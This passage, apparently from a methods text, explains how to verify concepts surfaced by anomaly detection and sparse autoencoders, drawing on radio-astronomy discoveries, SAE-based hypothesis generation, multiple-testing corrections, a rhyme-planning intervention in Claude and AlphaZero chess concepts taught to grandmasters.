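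Andersson, Lintott and colleagues (2025), in *Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning*, could estimate completeness because volunteers had already examined every record in the dataset. It held 8,874 brightness records from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa, and ten volunteers looked at each. An astronomer then checked the 381 that at least four volunteers had marked as changing and confirmed 168, of which 142 were new finds.

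More than half of the 168 changing sources were in the 10% of records that Astronomaly ranked as most unusual. An astronomer checking those roughly 890 records would have found about 84 changing sources, compared with about 17 in a random selection of the same size. When people also rated 2% of the records, the share recovered rose by up to 20 percentage points. However, the answer key contains only what the volunteers noticed. A real changing source that only three volunteers had marked would have counted as a false alarm if Astronomaly had ranked it highly.

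A newer study of MeerKAT images shows why even simple scores need a null control. In *Prospecting MeerKAT Continuum Data for Enigmatic Radio Sources*, Ventura, Thorat and colleagues (2026) labelled 58 sources as "exotic" and 2,049 as "typical", and acknowledge that "exotic" is subjective. They trained an autoencoder on typical sources and tested it on equal numbers of each kind. Its average F1 was 0.78, and its F2, which gives more weight to recall, was 0.87. They compare both scores with 0.5 for random guessing. But a program that called every source exotic would score 0.67 on F1 and 0.83 on F2, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. The autoencoder did learn something, but its F2 was only 0.04 higher than this program's.

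### Odd radio circles

Anna Kapińska made EMU's best-known unexpected discovery by eye in 2019, when she noticed a faint ring while browsing images from the survey's pilot phase. Ray Norris and colleagues reported four such objects and called them odd radio circles. Three came from the pilot survey and one from older data taken with a telescope in India.

Processing errors can produce rings in radio images, so the team had to rule them out. They observed the first circle again with the Australia Telescope Compact Array, which has different antennas and a different processing system, and the circle was still there. The circle in the Indian data was further evidence against a fault in one telescope. Later, MeerKAT produced a much sharper image of the first circle, showing a ring more than a million light years across with a distant galaxy at its centre.

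These observations confirmed that the circles were real but did not establish their cause. Proposed explanations include a shock wave from merging black holes and a wind from a burst of star formation. Once astronomers had examples, they could also use software to search for more. *Discovery of Odd Radio Circles and Other Peculiars in the First Year* (2025) used object detection on EMU's first year of data. It notes that most machine-learning methods flag many anomalies of no scientific interest.

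### The microwave oven at Parkes

In 2007, astronomers reported the Lorimer burst, the first known fast radio burst, which they had found in old data from the Parkes radio telescope. The pulse was extremely bright, and its lower frequencies arrived later than its higher ones, as they would after travelling billions of light years.

In 2011, Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues reported 16 Parkes signals with a delay similar to the Lorimer burst's. They named the signals perytons. The telescope's receiver observes 13 patches of sky at once, and the perytons appeared in all 13, so they almost certainly came from nearby. Nobody knew what produced them, and their resemblance to the Lorimer burst made some astronomers doubt that the burst came from space.

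Astronomers found the cause of the perytons after the observatory installed a new interference monitor. In January 2015, Emily Petroff and colleagues detected three perytons, and each time the monitor recorded a strong signal at around 2.4 GHz, the frequency that microwave ovens use. They then experimented with the ovens on the site and found that they could produce a peryton by opening an oven's door while it was still running, if the telescope was pointing in a suitable direction.

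The Lorimer burst was strong in only a few of the 13 patches, as a signal from one point in the sky should be. Other telescopes have since detected many more fast radio bursts, including some repeating ones that astronomers have traced to particular galaxies.

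## Checking a single newly found concept

Null controls, planted features and repeat runs show how far to trust a tool as a whole. An analyst who has just read that surprise may predict clicks needs to know whether that particular finding is right. It can be right even if most of the tool's other findings are wrong.

Suppose only 20% of a tool's finds are real, and an analyst has a check that passes 90% of real finds and 5% of false ones. Out of 1,000 finds, 180 real ones and 40 false ones will pass, so a find that passes has an 82% chance of being real. Passing a second check with the same error rates raises this to 99%, but only if false finds don't pass both checks for the same reason, such as two language models misreading a text in the same way.

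### From a description to a test outside the tool

Take an SAE trained on an online shop's complaints, with one latent that seems to respond to a chemical smell. An analyst can check it in this order:

1. Describe the concept in words, such as "a chemical smell from the packaging".
2. Use the description to predict which fresh complaints will activate the latent, then compare the predictions with what happens.
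3. Write down rival descriptions and collect near misses, texts on which the rivals make different predictions.
4. Intervene. In a language model, one can raise or lower the latent and see whether the output changes as expected. If the SAE only reads documents, one can delete the sentence about the smell and see whether the latent switches off.
5. Test a consequence that doesn't involve the tool. If a new glue causes the smell, the complaints should come mostly from parcels packed after the warehouse started using it.

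Biologists did the equivalent of the last step when they bred mice to confirm the discovery of the ionocyte, and astronomers did it when they observed the first odd radio circle with a second telescope.

Near misses matter because several descriptions can fit the obvious examples equally well. Here are invented results for four groups of 25 complaints:

| Complaint mentions | Latent fires on | "Chemical smell from packaging" predicts | "Unpleasant smell" predicts | "Packaging problem" predicts |
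|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical smell from packaging | 23 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Smell from the product itself | 21 | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Torn packaging, no smell | 2 | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| None of these | 0 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

On only the first and last groups, each of the three descriptions is correct for 48 of the 50 complaints. Over all 100 complaints, "unpleasant smell" is correct for 92, the original description for 75 and "packaging problem" for 54. The latent therefore responds to smells in general, and a shop that changed its packaging because of this latent might be fixing the wrong thing.

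### How a language model names a latent

Researchers usually have a language model describe the latents, which is called automated interpretation. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers give the model both texts on which the latent has a high value and texts on which it has a low one. To score the description, researchers have a language model mark which other texts contain the concept, then measure how well its marks agree with the latent's values.

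*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a careful version of this. GPT-4o wrote three descriptions of each latent, each based on a different sample of ten texts from the top tenth of the latent's nonzero values and ten from the bottom tenth. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked for each described concept in 100 strongly activating texts and 100 weakly activating ones, and the researchers kept the description with the highest F1. If the smaller model finds a concept in 80 of the strong texts and 20 of the weak ones, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

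The choice of examples affects the description. On a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using only the strongest tenth of the examples could produce the description "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that fired on European leaders in general.

The quality of a latent's description also depends on luck. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 latents trained on restaurant reviews. The median F1 was 0.79 for a latent's best description and 0.53 for its worst. For one latent, the best description, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 10% of the variation in star ratings, while the worst, about managers responding to a problem, explained 0.3%. An analyst who had seen only the worst description would probably have discarded a useful latent.

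A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the latent represents anything important. SAEs whose decoders stayed close to their random starting directions scored almost as high as fully trained ones.

### Concepts that have no name

Automated interpretation favours concepts that people already have, because the language model has to answer in existing words and a second model has to be able to apply them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* adds to this bias by prompting for concrete attributes rather than abstract concepts, and by instructing the annotating model to answer "no" when it is uncertain. These are sensible ways to avoid vague hypotheses, but they also make it harder for an unfamiliar concept to score well.

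A latent can respond perfectly to a pattern nobody has named and still score poorly. The closest familiar description might apply to 60 of the 100 texts that activate the latent strongly and 40 of the 100 that activate it weakly, for an F1 of 0.6. A latent that responds to a meaningless jumble could get the same score. A low score may therefore mean that the latent is useless, that the model missed the right description, or that no short description exists yet.

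An analyst can test whether a person can learn to recognize a concept without asking them to describe it. The analyst shows them 20 texts that activate the latent and 20 that don't, then asks them to sort 40 new ones, half of each kind. A person who was guessing would get 30 or more right only about once in 1,000 attempts. Somebody who scores that high has learned part of the pattern, even if they can't explain it. The analyst should still check that they weren't relying on something trivial, such as text length.

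If the analyst is trying to predict an outcome, they can also measure how much information the descriptions lose. Movva and colleagues predicted reviews' star ratings first from the values of 20 selected latents and then from yes-or-no annotations based on the latents' descriptions. The share of variation explained fell by 0.06. For speeches in the US Congress, the same step caused no loss. The loss on reviews shows where to look for latents that represent unnamed concepts, but it doesn't prove that there are any, because annotation mistakes or the change from numbers to yes-or-no answers could also explain it.

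### Testing 20 hypotheses at once

Suppose an analyst tests 20 concepts that have no connection with clicks. At the usual 5% significance level, one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false pass is then just under 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to confirm. An effect large enough to pass a test at the 5% level 85% of the time would pass the stricter test only about half the time.

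The analyst must divide the significance threshold by the number of concepts tested, not the number reported. Someone who tries 288 latents on the test data and reports the best 20 should use 0.05/288, or about 0.00017. Selecting the 20 on separate data first is better, because the correction then needs to cover only those 20. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that methods for generating many hypotheses should come with methods for testing many.

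### What predicted clicks, stars and parties

Movva and colleagues did select their hypotheses and test them on separate data. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts. It then fits a regression, adjusted to give all but 20 latents a weight of zero, and has a language model describe the remaining 20. To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini marked held-out texts for each described concept, and a second regression checked whether each concept predicted the outcome when the other 19 were held constant. Because this test didn't use the latents, it tested the descriptions themselves.

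They applied the method to three questions:

- Which of two headlines for the same article on the website Upworthy got more clicks?
- How many stars did a restaurant review on Yelp give?
- Did a Republican or a Democrat give a speech in the Congress of 2005–07?

There were three rival methods. BERTopic groups similar texts and names the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses after seeing labelled examples. The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses passed at the 0.0025 level:

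| | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

If none of the 60 hypotheses had been real, an average of 0.15 would have passed, so chance can't explain the 45 that did. Part of the lead over rival methods comes from the selection and naming steps. When the researchers ran the same procedure on the individual numbers in the embeddings, without an SAE, 30 of 60 hypotheses passed, which is still more than with any rival method. The descriptions fit much better with the SAE, with an average F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.55.

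A hypothesis can pass the test without being interesting. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly by using hypotheses such as disappointment with the overall experience, which almost restates the rating. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* therefore includes ratings by three computational social scientists from outside the team. They rated every hypothesis about headlines and speeches that had passed, and the hypotheses weren't grouped by method. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful and 29 were clear enough to apply to new texts. Twenty-three were both, compared with seven for BERTopic, the runner-up. BERTopic had only 11 hypotheses to rate, so the difference in the share that were both (77% against 64%) is much smaller than the difference in number.

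Some confirmed hypotheses also had tiny effects. For example, speeches about economic growth were only one percentage point more likely than other speeches to come from a Republican. This hypothesis passed because the regression held the other concepts constant.

A larger effect can have an uninteresting explanation. Speeches containing "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 points more likely to come from a Republican. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party handles much of the routine business, so the phrase may reflect which party was in control rather than what Republicans believe. If so, the difference should shrink or reverse in speeches from the next Congress, which Democrats controlled. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes controlling for such factors when selecting latents.

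The evidence on headlines is better because Upworthy showed visitors different headlines at random, so any difference in clicks beyond chance was caused by the headlines. But two headlines may differ in several ways, so this doesn't show that surprise was the cause. To test that, someone could write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise and show them to new readers.

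The new hypotheses added to earlier research. When Movva and colleagues repeated the headline test while controlling for five hypotheses from a previous study of the same data, all 15 of their own hypotheses still passed. But these hypotheses are new answers made from familiar concepts, so they don't show that the method can find a concept without a name.

### Changing a planned rhyme

The discovery that a language model plans its rhymes shows what an intervention can add. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which ended in that word.

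The researchers thought these units represented the planned last word. But carrots are associated with rabbits, so the units might only have reflected the topic. Changing the units can help distinguish the two explanations. If the units represent the planned word, both the ending and the words leading up to it should change.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" units, the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit", which also fits the rhyme. They also activated the units for either "rabbit" or "green" before the second line of 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, often rewriting the whole line to make it fit. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow.

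Lines rarely end in "green" by chance, so 70% is strong evidence that these units can control the ending. It is weaker evidence that they normally do, since forcing a unit on may produce effects the unit wouldn't otherwise have. The suppression experiment is better evidence of normal control, because it removed something the model was already using.

Another team has since found similar behaviour without a dictionary of latents. *What's the Plan?* (2026) steered 23 openly available models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using differences between average activations. This changed both the rhymes and the words before them. The paper describes the original study as qualitative, so the larger sample is a useful addition. The simpler method also makes it unlikely that the first result was an artefact of Anthropic's tool.

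### Teaching new chess ideas to grandmasters

The most ambitious attempt to confirm concepts that people lack is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched without an SAE, looking for positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version might have learned something there.

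For each such position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives. They then searched for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activation along a worse one. Each direction was a candidate concept.

The researchers filtered the candidates in two ways. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The student trained on some of those positions and had to find the right moves in others. As a control, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved less on the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the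 candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions of the activations in each set. A concept passed if, for every number of directions they tried, the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

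The novelty filter measures whether a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, so a familiar idea that people seldom use could also pass. Schut and colleagues suggest that much of the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines known ideas and when it applies them.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never had to put the concepts into words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

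| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the puzzles after training were different from those before it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. If the second set was easier, the players could have scored higher without learning anything.

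The experiment with grandmasters also had no control group that studied something else. Instead of learning the particular concepts, the grandmasters may have learned that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. The experiment with AI students did control for this. A better version of the grandmaster experiment would have half the players study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts, and would swap the two sets of puzzles for half of each group.

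The players called some of the ideas new or unnatural and could explain why several of the moves worked, which offers some further support. The study is encouraging evidence that people can learn from concepts found inside a network, but it doesn't establish that the four players learned concepts that were new to chess.

### Reporting the yield

Three striking examples mean one thing if an analyst inspected ten latents and another if they inspected 3,000. Readers need the numbers at each stage to tell the difference. For headlines and speeches combined, Movva and colleagues' results look like this:

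| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Latents in the SAEs | 4,384 |
| Selected on the training data | 40 |
| Predicted the outcome on held-out data | 30 |
| Also rated helpful and clear | 23 |

The 23 hypotheses that passed are 58% of those tested but correspond to only 0.5% of the latents. Neither percentage measures the tool's reliability, because most latents were never tested and many may represent real concepts that have nothing to do with clicks or parties. The pass rate also depends on how many hypotheses are requested. When the researchers asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches instead of 20, the number that passed rose from 15 to 33, but the share fell from 75% to 33%.

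An analyst should record how they chose the candidates, how many they inspected, and why they discarded any. The record should include candidates they gave up on after a quick look, since leaving those out makes the yield seem higher. Deciding before they start what counts as confirmation also helps.

Latents that nobody could describe should be counted separately from those that failed a test. Suppose an analyst inspects 200 latents, confirms 12, rejects 150 and can't make sense of 38. The yield is at least 6%, and would be 25% if all 38 turned out to be real. Publishing the 38 with their example texts would let others try to identify them.
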